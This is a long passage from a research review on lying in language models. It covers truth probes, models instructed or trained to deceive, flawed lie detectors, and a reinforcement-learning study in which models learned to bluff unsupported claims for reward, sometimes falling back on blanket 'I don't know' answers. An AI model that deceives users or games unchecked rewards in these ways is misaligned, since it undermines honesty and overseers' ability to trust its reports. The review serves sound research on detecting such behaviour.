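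Changes to the experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give each question only two options, so that a liar would have one wrong answer to give. If the gap disappeared, the likely cause would be the need to choose between wrong answers. To test the effect of an unusual instruction, researchers could have a model find the correct answer and reply with the next letter of the alphabet, with D becoming A. Everyone would know the code, so the reply would not be false. If this took as many tokens as lying, there would be little reason to think that falsehood itself requires extra reasoning. For the indifferent role, researchers could remove the request to think carefully and ask for a random letter.

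Like most of the human experiments, this one studied falsehoods told on instruction, with nobody to deceive. Some were not clearly falsehoods, because questions about what someone ought to do may have no factual answer. Morales and colleagues cite Taylor and Bergen's analysis of four models, including GPT-OSS, that misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive. The models' reasoning was longer in those cases, which suggests that the pattern is not just a reaction to being given a strange role. But difficult situations might both lengthen the reasoning and make misrepresentation more likely.

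Morales and colleagues also suggest testing models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, to behave dishonestly. Such a model might lie without using any extra tokens, but we could not tell from the token count whether it had stopped working out the truth or whether the false answer had only become a habit, as it probably had for the students who practised their lies.

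## What models represent when they are told or trained to answer falsely

When a model lies without writing out any reasoning, its activations may still show whether it has worked out the truth. Researchers have studied this mostly in models prompted to lie, which usually still seem to represent the truth. The evidence is harder to interpret for models trained to answer falsely, partly because a truth probe's failure can look just like the model no longer representing the truth.

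### Lying on instruction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, fed about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics to two small models. They trained a classifier on the models' activations for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. Depending on the model, it classified 71 to 83% of the sentences correctly on average. When asked directly, with a few solved examples, one of the models did hardly better than guessing.

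Despite the title, nobody had told these models to lie, and a model can write a false statement that a classifier would flag and still not be lying. Models write one piece of text at a time and can't revise it. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest", a likely opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. That sentence is hard to finish truthfully, and GPT-4 wrongly wrote that Pluto was the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

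A mismatch between a probe and a model's answer can also come from uncertainty. If the probe gives a statement a 55% chance of being true and the model's answer implies 45%, the two disagree, but this is hardly evidence of a hidden belief. Across several models and datasets, most mismatches occurred where either the probe or the answer was uncertain.

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) reduced this problem by using only easy statements, which a smaller version of Llama 2 70B had classified correctly with high confidence. Llama 2 70B was then told to lie about whether each statement was true. With the best prompts, it gave the correct answer less than 5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

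Campbell and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones while the model was answering honestly, then applied them while it was lying. A model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In the early and middle layers, some probes were still right about 90% of the time. After about layer 23, many were right only about 10% of the time, so they usually classified true statements as false and false statements as true. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first works out whether the statement is true and then reverses the result, much as Debey and colleagues proposed for people.

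To test this, they copied activations from an honest run of the model into layers 19 to 23 of a lying run. This raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying the activations of only 46 attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, raised it to 83% on a set of scientific facts. This is good evidence about where the reversal happens. But the copied activations may have contained the honest answer, so the experiment can't show that the truth was still available in the lying run.

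In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie in answer to questions it rarely got wrong, and switched off selected attention heads by setting their output to zero. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered its rate of false answers to its ordinary error rate. In one example, the model described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans, but as the founder of Amazon when 20 heads were switched off.

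Switching off an attention head adds no information, so the truth must still have been stored somewhere in the model, though the model may not have retrieved it while lying. Huan and colleagues also disrupted the lies by blocking attention to words such as "lie" in the prompt, so some of the heads they switched off may carry the instruction to lie. Without that instruction, the model would answer honestly, like a person who didn't hear the request.

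In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined how an instruction to deceive changes a model's activations from layer to layer. They had models label statements as true or false after telling them to be truthful, telling them to deceive by answering incorrectly, or saying nothing about honesty. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97% of simple statements, such as that Tokyo is in Japan, correctly when told to be truthful and 10% when told to deceive. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 98% and 16%. But Mistral 7B still labelled 92% correctly when told to deceive, so researchers can't assume that a model lies whenever it is told to.

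Long and colleagues then analysed Llama and Gemma with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. The truthful and neutral instructions produced almost the same average pattern of features in every layer of Llama. The deceptive instruction produced a very different pattern, especially in layers 10 to 16. The difference also appeared with longer and messier statements.

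An instruction to deceive therefore changes a model's processing well before it answers. This change may have little to do with truth, because the deceptive prompt also contained words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", which might activate different features regardless of the statement. An agreed code, like the one suggested earlier for reasoning tokens, would again be a useful comparison.

Long and colleagues also trained probes, and concluded from them that the model keeps the facts and changes only the answer, in its later layers. But they trained separate probes for each instruction, to predict the answer that the instruction called for. When the instruction is to deceive, that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing a probe's output predicts the truth equally well. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show which of the two the model represents.

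### A secret for an ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game to separate the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It replies with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial (for example, L for 0 and K for 1), so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

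| Who is asking | The true bit | What the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations in which the model should be honest (the first two rows), the true bit is always the same as the answer the model should give. Training a probe to detect the truth would therefore use the same activations and labels as training one to detect the prescribed answer, and would produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". The training data can't show which of the two the probe detects, and testing it on more conversations with allies wouldn't help.

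Someone watching the car seller could make the same mistake. If they have seen him only at home, where he is honest about cars, they might notice that he smiles whenever he calls one good. He might be smiling because the car is good or because he is about to praise it. They can find out only by watching him praise a bad car to a buyer.

With rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for the truth, it therefore ranks incorrectly for the prescribed answer, so

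AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model. A probe that scores 0.1 at detecting truth on rivals scores 0.9 at detecting the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu instructed some models to deceive rivals and trained others to do so by reinforcement learning. In training, a model typically gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to an ally; it gained 1.5 for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a model that told allies the truth and lied to rivals would average 1.25 points per trial. A model that lied to everyone would average 0.25, and one that told everyone the truth would average −0.5.

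Jayabahu then trained one truth probe on conversations with allies and another on conversations with both allies and rivals, and tested both probes on new conversations with rivals. The table gives AUROCs for the final layer of some of the models.

| Model | How it learned to answer rivals | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (average of three training runs) | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
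| Qwen 2.5 14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

After Gemma was trained with rewards, the first probe ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, so it must have detected something closely related to the truth. The second probe ranked every pair correctly from the same activations. A reversed reading is therefore not evidence that rewards have taught a model to hide the truth or stop representing it.

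Jayabahu reports that truth probes in other researchers' experiments also fell below chance after ordinary reward training that wasn't designed to make them fail. Jayabahu says these results don't by themselves show that the models stopped representing the truth, but doesn't claim that perfect aliasing explains them.

The Llama model in the last row needs a different explanation. It gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half its answers were false by chance, and the 46.5% isn't evidence of occasional lying. Both probes could still detect the bit.

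The second probe was not just reconstructing the bit from who was asking and what the model should answer. Let r be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival, let y be the prescribed answer, and suppose that some weighted sum ur + vy + c is positive when the bit is 1 and negative when it is 0. The four rows of the first table then require:

c < 0

v + c > 0

u + v + c < 0

u + c > 0

Adding the second and fourth lines gives u + v + 2c > 0, but adding the first and third gives u + v + 2c < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. Because the probe is a weighted sum, the activations must contain some information about the bit besides separate records of the role and the prescribed answer.

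The comparison between the probes is not entirely fair, because the second was trained on about twice as many examples. It also needed conversations in which the model lied, labelled with the truth, and a developer who has not yet caught a model lying may have none.

### A copy of the prompt

The main limit of Jayabahu's result is that the prompt states the bit. The model may simply carry a copy of it through to the final layer, and the probe may be reading that copy. The second probe could already detect the bit perfectly by the fourth layer of the reward-trained Gemma, as one would expect if the model were copying it. The result therefore shows that the model contains the information, but not that it represents it as true.

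Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and says that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In Gemma, a probe trained on both roles performed at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers, so it was probably detecting the result of a calculation rather than a copied word. But none of the models lied reliably in this version, and three attempts to use rewards to teach one to do so failed. The experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model that reliably lies about something it has worked out.

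A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, and such use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for calling a state belief-like. Jayabahu tested for it by pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the second probe's truth direction, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the Gemma that lied on instruction, pushing along the first probe's direction changed the answers much more than pushing along the second's, although the second was far better at detecting the truth.

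Still, some part of the reward-trained Gemma must use the bit, because a model can't give a rival the opposite answer every time without it. It is unknown whether the model relies on the information that the probe finds in the final layer or has already used the bit by then. Either way, this model did not need to lose the truth to deceive rivals, and losing it would have made consistent deception impossible.

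Comparisons between prompts or training stages can also mislead when researchers fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording's conversations with allies scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe from another wording scored 0.986 on the same activations. Both probes had been perfect with allies. The first result would suggest that the wording had reversed the model's representation of the truth, and the second that it had hardly changed it.

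Aliasing also affects probes outside this game. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested existing probes on cases in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, is given in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer, 11, is given in square brackets. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on another.

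Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts together with questions that the model had to answer incorrectly, so that obeying the prompt conflicted with telling the truth. The probe scored 1.000 on all three of their tests, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they had designed its training to remove exactly the confusions that the tests check for. More impressively, it scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction, a situation absent from its training. But in another model, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests and only 0.171 on the role-play answers. There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

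### Training on wrong answers

Jayabahu's models learned to lie only to rivals, which required them to keep track of the truth. A model trained to give everyone wrong answers has less need to do so. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They made five sets of answers for each subject, ranging from slightly wrong to nonsensical.

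After fine-tuning on wrong answers, the model gave similarly wrong answers to new questions in the same subject. But in multiple-choice questions, it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. A truth probe separated true answers from false ones less well when the training answers were more wrong. The model may have come to treat true and false answers as more alike, or fine-tuning may have changed where it represents the difference. The multiple-choice results make it unlikely that the model had simply adopted the false answers as true.

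In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model to assert a single falsehood about a recent event, and repeated this for 12 events. With one method, the training examples came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. With the other, they came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true and had consequences. Both methods produced models that stated the falsehood. According to the truth probe, models trained with the story method believed the truth less than those trained with the other method, and most of them rated the false version as more likely than the true one.

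Training on falsehoods also led models to give misaligned answers, such as harmful ones, to unrelated questions. Models that had learned the most severely wrong mathematics answers did this for over 60% of the questions, compared with 4% for models that had learned mildly wrong ones. In the second experiment, the effect was stronger when the model kept more of its belief in the truth, and the story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from a conflict between what a model asserts and what it believes. That is plausible, but the two kinds of training examples also differed in wording, which could have affected the model in other ways.

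The two training methods are like two ways a dealer could get a seller to tell buyers that a gearbox is new. The dealer could order him to say so or show him a forged service record. The seller would make the same claim either way, but he would be lying only in the first case.

### Knowing what a model believes before calling it a liar

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that this ambiguity is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. That requires knowing what the model believed and was trying to do, which is much of what the detector is supposed to reveal.

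A false answer may be little more than a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to the whining of a dog that stands at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that its owner has drawn the wrong conclusion, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, reflex is the better explanation. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also acting on reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. The same may be true of Jayabahu's models, which answer rivals falsely, but the game doesn't test whether they do so in order to be believed.

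A model may also say something false without hiding that it is false. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and allowed only a one-letter reply. Knowingly giving a wrong answer would normally count as a lie, but Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the request for a letter.

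Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen under most questioning, though strong evidence could change its answer. It gave up the claim more easily when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. The first prompt may therefore have given Gemini a false belief about itself, in which case it was mistaken, not lying. This is a problem for tests such as MASK, which assume that a model under pressure still believes the answers it gave to neutral prompts.

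Researchers can label some lies by reading the model's written reasoning, which may contain the truth and a plan to conceal it. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, but it would mislabel any lie as honest if the reasoning didn't mention it. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief, but they still have to check whether the model has adopted the belief or only learned to recite it.

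*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. When a probe detects no lie in such a model, there may be no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked their beliefs. One had learned to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated a first-person sentence into French, it used feminine endings and explained in its reasoning that the user was female. When the user asked about their gender directly, it reasoned again that the user was female but answered that it had no information.

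They then tested several lie detectors on these models, measuring balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. Detectors that used activations or answer probabilities typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that were only instructed to lie, and between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones, but Cooney and colleagues found that correcting the released code lowered the share of deceptive answers caught to 73%.

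In these models, a probe could do no better than guessing even though the truth appeared in the model's own reasoning. So neither a reading near chance nor a reversed reading proves that the model no longer represents the truth. A second language model that read the reasoning scored much higher, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They acknowledge that the method is partly circular, because verifying that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection. Their check would have excluded a model that concealed its belief in both its reasoning and its answers, so their results are weak evidence of how well any detector would work on such a model.

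## A model rewarded for claims it cannot support

People who keep up a lie for years usually do so because they keep benefiting from it. The closest experiment on language models is in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026). Bottman and Oblomkov took models that were almost entirely honest and trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded one kind of claim without checking it. They call a false claim of this kind a bluff. In the runs where bluffing took over early, the model had bluffed well over 10,000 times by the end.

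Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether repeating a falsehood changes what a model treats as true, using a truth probe they had fitted before training began. Their experiment can't show whether believing a falsehood makes it more convincing, because the model was rewarded automatically, whether or not anyone believed the bluff.

### The task and the reward

The main task is a logic puzzle. The model receives some facts, some rules and a goal, and has to answer whether the goal can be derived. Suppose that p1 and p2 are facts, p4 is the goal, and there are three rules:

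- p3 follows from p1 and p2
- p4 follows from p3
- p5 follows from p6

Here the goal, p4, is derivable because the facts give p3 and p3 gives p4. If the second rule derived p4 from p6 instead, p4 would be underivable, because nothing gives p6. The real puzzles had 20 statements, not six, and each underivable puzzle differed from a derivable one by a single change of this kind.

The model has to support its answer with a certificate, which a program checks. The certificate is a proof if the answer is "derivable", and a list of everything that does follow, with reasons, if the answer is "underivable". In the altered example, the list would contain p1, p2 and p3.

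| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | b |
| "Underivable" with a valid list | r |
| "Underivable" with an invalid list | 0 |

An underivable goal has no valid proof, so answering "derivable" is a bluff. The bluff always earns b, while the honest answer earns r only if the model gets the whole list right.

Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproved claims to imitate a problem in training models to check computer programs. Tests can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so a reward based on tests will reward a model for calling a buggy program correct whenever the tests miss the bug. This problem is avoidable in the logic task, where the model stayed at least 90% honest when Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid certificates.

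### When bluffing pays better

Let p be the chance that the model's list passes the check when it answers "underivable". An honest attempt then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to the same puzzle, and training makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the group's average and less likely if it earned less. Suppose that k of n answers to an underivable puzzle are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. On average:

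group's reward = [kb + (n − k)pr] / n

bluff's reward minus the group's = (n − k)(b − pr) / n

attempt's reward minus the group's = k(pr − b) / n

If a group contains both attempts and bluffs, training therefore favours the attempts when pr is greater than b and the bluffs when pr is less than b. The simple prediction is that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1.

The main model had a success rate of 0.77 before reinforcement learning, and the reward for a bluff was 0.6. For honest attempts to average more than bluffs, the reward for a successful honest answer therefore had to exceed 0.6/0.77, or about 0.78. If that reward were only 0.62, honest attempts would average 0.48. In a group of two bluffs and six honest attempts, the average reward would be 0.51, so each bluff would be 0.09 above it and the attempts would average 0.03 below it. Training would then teach the model to bluff, even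 though its honest attempts succeed about three times in four. If the reward were 0.83, honest attempts would average 0.64, and training would favour honesty.

### Why training moves the threshold

This calculation treats the success rate as fixed, but practice raises it. Only valid lists earn r, so training makes the model better at writing them. With r at 0.737, an attempt initially earns 0.57, slightly less than a bluff. If the success rate reaches 0.82, an attempt earns more than a bluff. But the model improves only by making attempts, and each step of training makes them rarer. The model stays honest if its success rate rises far enough before it stops making attempts, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call the process a race.

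To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call a lottery. It rewarded the answer "underivable" at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the list was valid. An honest answer had the same expected reward at the start, but getting better at writing lists did not increase that reward. They compared nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold. With the checker, five runs stayed honest or became honest again, two ended in between and two collapsed. With the lottery, all nine collapsed.

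The derivable puzzles also affect the threshold, because training the model to answer "derivable" where that is correct makes it more likely to give that answer everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this from the model's gradients, which show how a training step on one puzzle changes the answer to another. Before reinforcement learning, a step on a derivable puzzle moved the answer to an underivable one about as much as a step on another underivable puzzle did (a ratio of 1.03). The model therefore behaved almost as if it had a single tendency to answer "derivable" across all the puzzles.

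They add this pull to the threshold as a term κ, so that a training step increases honesty when

pr / b > 1 + κ

Here p gives more weight to puzzles on which the model still varies its answer. For the main model, 1 + κ began at about 3.7, so the model at first moved towards bluffing even when honesty earned more reward. This effect faded within about 13 to 18 steps. By then the model nearly always answered "derivable" on derivable puzzles, and when all the answers in a group agree, training does not favour either verdict.

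### Which runs collapsed

Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share of new underivable puzzles that the model called underivable. They counted a run as surviving if this share ended at 60% or more, and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. The table shows the runs that started from the main model, which was about 99% honest before reinforcement learning. The reward for a bluff was 0.6 in all of these runs.

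| Reward for a valid honest answer (r) | pr/b at the start | Lowest honesty measured, with checker | Final honesty, with checker | Final honesty, with lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.40 | 0% | 0% | not run |
| 0.47 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | not run |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | 0% | 0% (two seeds) | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.93 | 7% and 40% | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.74 | 0.95 | 6–48% | 68–85% (four seeds) | 0–1% |
| 0.83 | 1.07 | 84% and 93% | 94% and 96% | 87% |
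| 0.97 | 1.25 | 91% and 94% | 96% and 98% | not run |

The simple threshold predicts most of these results. The exceptions are just below it, where the checker gave the model enough time to improve. One run that started at a ratio of 0.95 fell to 6% honest after 80 steps but was back at 81% after 120. By step 160, the success rate in the four runs at this ratio had risen from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which made an honest attempt worth more than a bluff.

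Bottman and Oblomkov also tested harder puzzles, two models that judged computer programs, and a model that answered school mathematics problems. No run that started above the threshold was in a collapsed state at the end. But the program-checking models show that a high honesty score can be misleading. When the reward for finding bugs was three times the break-even level, they found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. Another model, trained only on buggy programs, eventually called every program buggy. It would have scored 100% for honesty even though it no longer distinguished correct programs from buggy ones.

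The mathematics model could safely answer "I don't know", because only wrong answers carried a penalty. When the penalty was four times the predicted threshold, the model gave this answer to at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This looks like feigned amnesia, but it doesn't show whether the trained model could still have solved those problems.

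The order of training also mattered. On harder puzzles, where the model's initial success rate was 0.66, three runs that started at a ratio of 0.92 ended between 20% and 47% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov then retrained the same starting model, at first rewarding only valid certificates, which raised its success rate to 0.77. Three runs from this improved model, with the same rewards as the earlier runs, ended between 78% and 82% honest. A model can therefore bluff partly because it is not yet good enough at supporting the honest answer.

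### What the fixed probe found

Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a truth probe to the main model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. They fitted the probe on 70% of 800 puzzles and tested it on the rest. They chose layer 27, where the probe classified 99% of the test puzzles correctly. A score above 0 meant "derivable" and below 0 meant "underivable".

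They then applied the same probe, with the same weights and cutoff, to ten collapsed models trained from the main one. It still ranked the puzzles well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99), but it now classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, which was also the answer the models gave.

In the collapsed models, underivable puzzles averaged between +2 and +13, and derivable ones between +22 and +27. The derivable puzzles still scored higher, but most puzzles in both groups were now above the cutoff. In the models that ended up honest, including some that had bluffed heavily and recovered, underivable puzzles averaged between −18 and −9.

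Bottman and Oblomkov also refitted the probe to each collapsed model, and these new probes were right at least 97.5% of the time. But refitting can hide changes in how a model represents the truth, because the new probe can use a different direction from the original. In Nabi's *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the direction that best separated two kinds of example changed considerably during GRPO training. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. The high AUROC of Bottman and Oblomkov's fixed probe shows that the original direction still separated the puzzles.

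### Bluffing or partial self-persuasion

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models were bluffing, because they still represented the truth but no longer reported it. The high AUROC supports this, since a model that had lost the distinction could not rank the puzzles so well. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a similar separation in a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a refitted probe showed no trend.

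But the probe's scores moved towards the false claim. Suppose a car seller privately rates cars from 1 to 10 and considers anything above 5 sound. After a year of praising every car, the seller's ratings of the bad ones have risen from 2 to 6, while ratings of the good ones have stayed at 9. The seller can still tell which cars are better, but now thinks the bad ones are sound. If the probe's score is like this private rating, the models had partly persuaded themselves.

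The comparison depends on the cutoff meaning the same thing before and after training. Bottman and Oblomkov set it using the original model, but training changed the activations, so a score of 0 may no longer mark the line between true and false. If training had added the same amount to every score, for example, the cutoff would misclassify many puzzles even though what the model treated as true had not changed.

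The probe may also have been detecting the answer the model was about to give, the ambiguity Jayabahu identified. When Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe, the model answered nearly every puzzle correctly, so the truth and the coming answer were almost always the same. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answer and then held the probe fixed, and its readings moved with the answer the model kept later in the conversation.

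A probe for the coming answer could have ranked the puzzles this well even though the collapsed models gave almost every puzzle the same answer, because a model can favour that answer more strongly in some cases than in others. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. The researchers compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" before answering. The margin in favour of "yes" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the margin required for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

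The same may have happened in the collapsed models. Training strengthened a general tendency to answer "derivable" across all the puzzles, which could have raised the probe's scores while leaving their order mostly intact. This is the simplest explanation, because Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements from before the training point to such a tendency. It is closer to bluffing than to self-persuasion, since the model would still distinguish between the puzzles, but it does not require the model to judge a goal underivable and then decide to hide this.

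The probe's classifications also did not exactly match the models' answers. One collapsed model answered honestly on only 1% of underivable puzzles, but the probe still classified 45% of them as underivable. In a run that ended 35% honest, the probe's overall accuracy was 87%, so it misclassified at most about a quarter of the underivable puzzles. If the scores do measure what the models treated as true, that changed less than their answers did.

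### Tests that could decide

Researchers could usefully repeat Villuri and colleagues' comparison on the collapsed models. They could measure how strongly each model leans towards "derivable" on each puzzle and check whether this ranks the puzzles as well as the probe does. They could then add a fixed amount to the score for "underivable" and let the model finish its answer. If the model became honest again and wrote valid lists, training probably changed little besides a general preference for one answer.

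Testing earlier layers could separate the model's judgement from its preparation of an answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Middle-layer probes fitted on prompts with the name Alice, which the models answered correctly, usually still found the right answer in Bob's prompts. Probes on later layers were less predictable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that GRPO changed a model's later layers most. The largest change in any one feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

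In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, a fixed probe at layer 25 ranked the puzzles even better than the one at layer 27, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the underivable puzzles had crossed the cutoff at layer 25 too. If they crossed it only after the middle layers, training had probably changed the model's answer but not its judgement. A shift that began as soon as the model had worked out the puzzle would be better evidence of self-persuasion.

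Researchers could also teach the original model to answer some users falsely and, as Jayabahu did, fit the probe on both true and false answers. They should still report a refitted probe beside the fixed one, because a fixed probe can fail for other reasons. Jayabahu fitted a probe on prompts that stated the secret bit, then applied it to cases where one model had to work the bit out. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.28, while refitted probes reached 1.00.

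None of these tests shows whether the collapsed models still use the distinction. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied this in small models trained on artificial sequences. They compared pairs of sequences that differed only in information the reward ignored, and measured how much swapping one for the other changed the model's decision. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models still contained this information but had largely stopped using it. A probe could still recover the part that helps predict the next token at 98% of the original level, but the decision's sensitivity to the ignored information had fallen to 15%.

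Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles already come in pairs, one derivable and one not, so researchers could replace a collapsed model's activations on an underivable puzzle with those from its derivable counterpart. The verdict would probably stay the same, but the supporting proof might change. If it did, the model would still be using the distinction between derivable and underivable puzzles. If nothing changed, the distinction might be only a trace of what the model once used, and "bluffing" would be too strong a word.

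The most direct test would use questions that don't ask for the rewarded verdict. Researchers could ask a collapsed model to list everything that follows from the facts, or to choose which missing fact would make the goal derivable. If the model was only bluffing, it should leave the goal off the list and choose a useful fact. If it had come to accept its own claim, it should include the goal or answer that nothing is missing. These tests resemble the ones Slocum and colleagues used for planted facts, and they wouldn't require interpreting a probe's cutoff.

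The evidence is also narrow for now. All ten collapsed models came from the same 3-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, and six had trained with the lottery. On the harder puzzles, the original probe was only 90% accurate, and its AUROC in six collapsed models was between 0.90 and 0.95. The puzzles were artificial, and the training lasted at most 160 steps. The probe was linear and used only one token position, before the model had written anything. If a model recognised that a goal was underivable only while trying to write the proof, this probe would have missed it.

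## Role-play, character training and implanted false facts

Bottman and Oblomkov's models bluffed thousands of times, but nobody has tested whether they came to reason from their false claims. Researchers have run such tests on models that learned to say false things in other ways, such as by playing a historical character or being trained on documents that treat a falsehood as fact. Some of these models drop the falsehood as soon as someone questions it, while others invent evidence to defend it.

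### Characters with outdated beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One statement for Darwin was that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, as most physicists then thought.

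Every statement in both sets is false today. If playing Darwin only made a model careless about the truth, a truth probe should score both sets as less false. If the role affects what the model treats as true, the change should be larger for the statements Darwin believed.

Sturgeon and colleagues put their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, into character in several ways. The simplest was a system prompt, instructions placed before the conversation, which described the character's identity, era and knowledge. Another was a list of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never gave the name. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in the character's voice. In a deeper method called character training, they wrote a short description of the character's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description over its usual ones, and then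 trained it on descriptions of itself that it had written as the character.

When the researchers asked for a name, birthplace or occupation, the prompted model always answered as the character, and the model fine-tuned on 300 answers did so 98% of the time. With all 32 items, the biographical list worked only about half the time, and mostly for famous characters.

### Speech, defence and reasoning

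Fine-tuning can change the direction along which a model represents truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new truth probe to each fine-tuned model and converted the scores to a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

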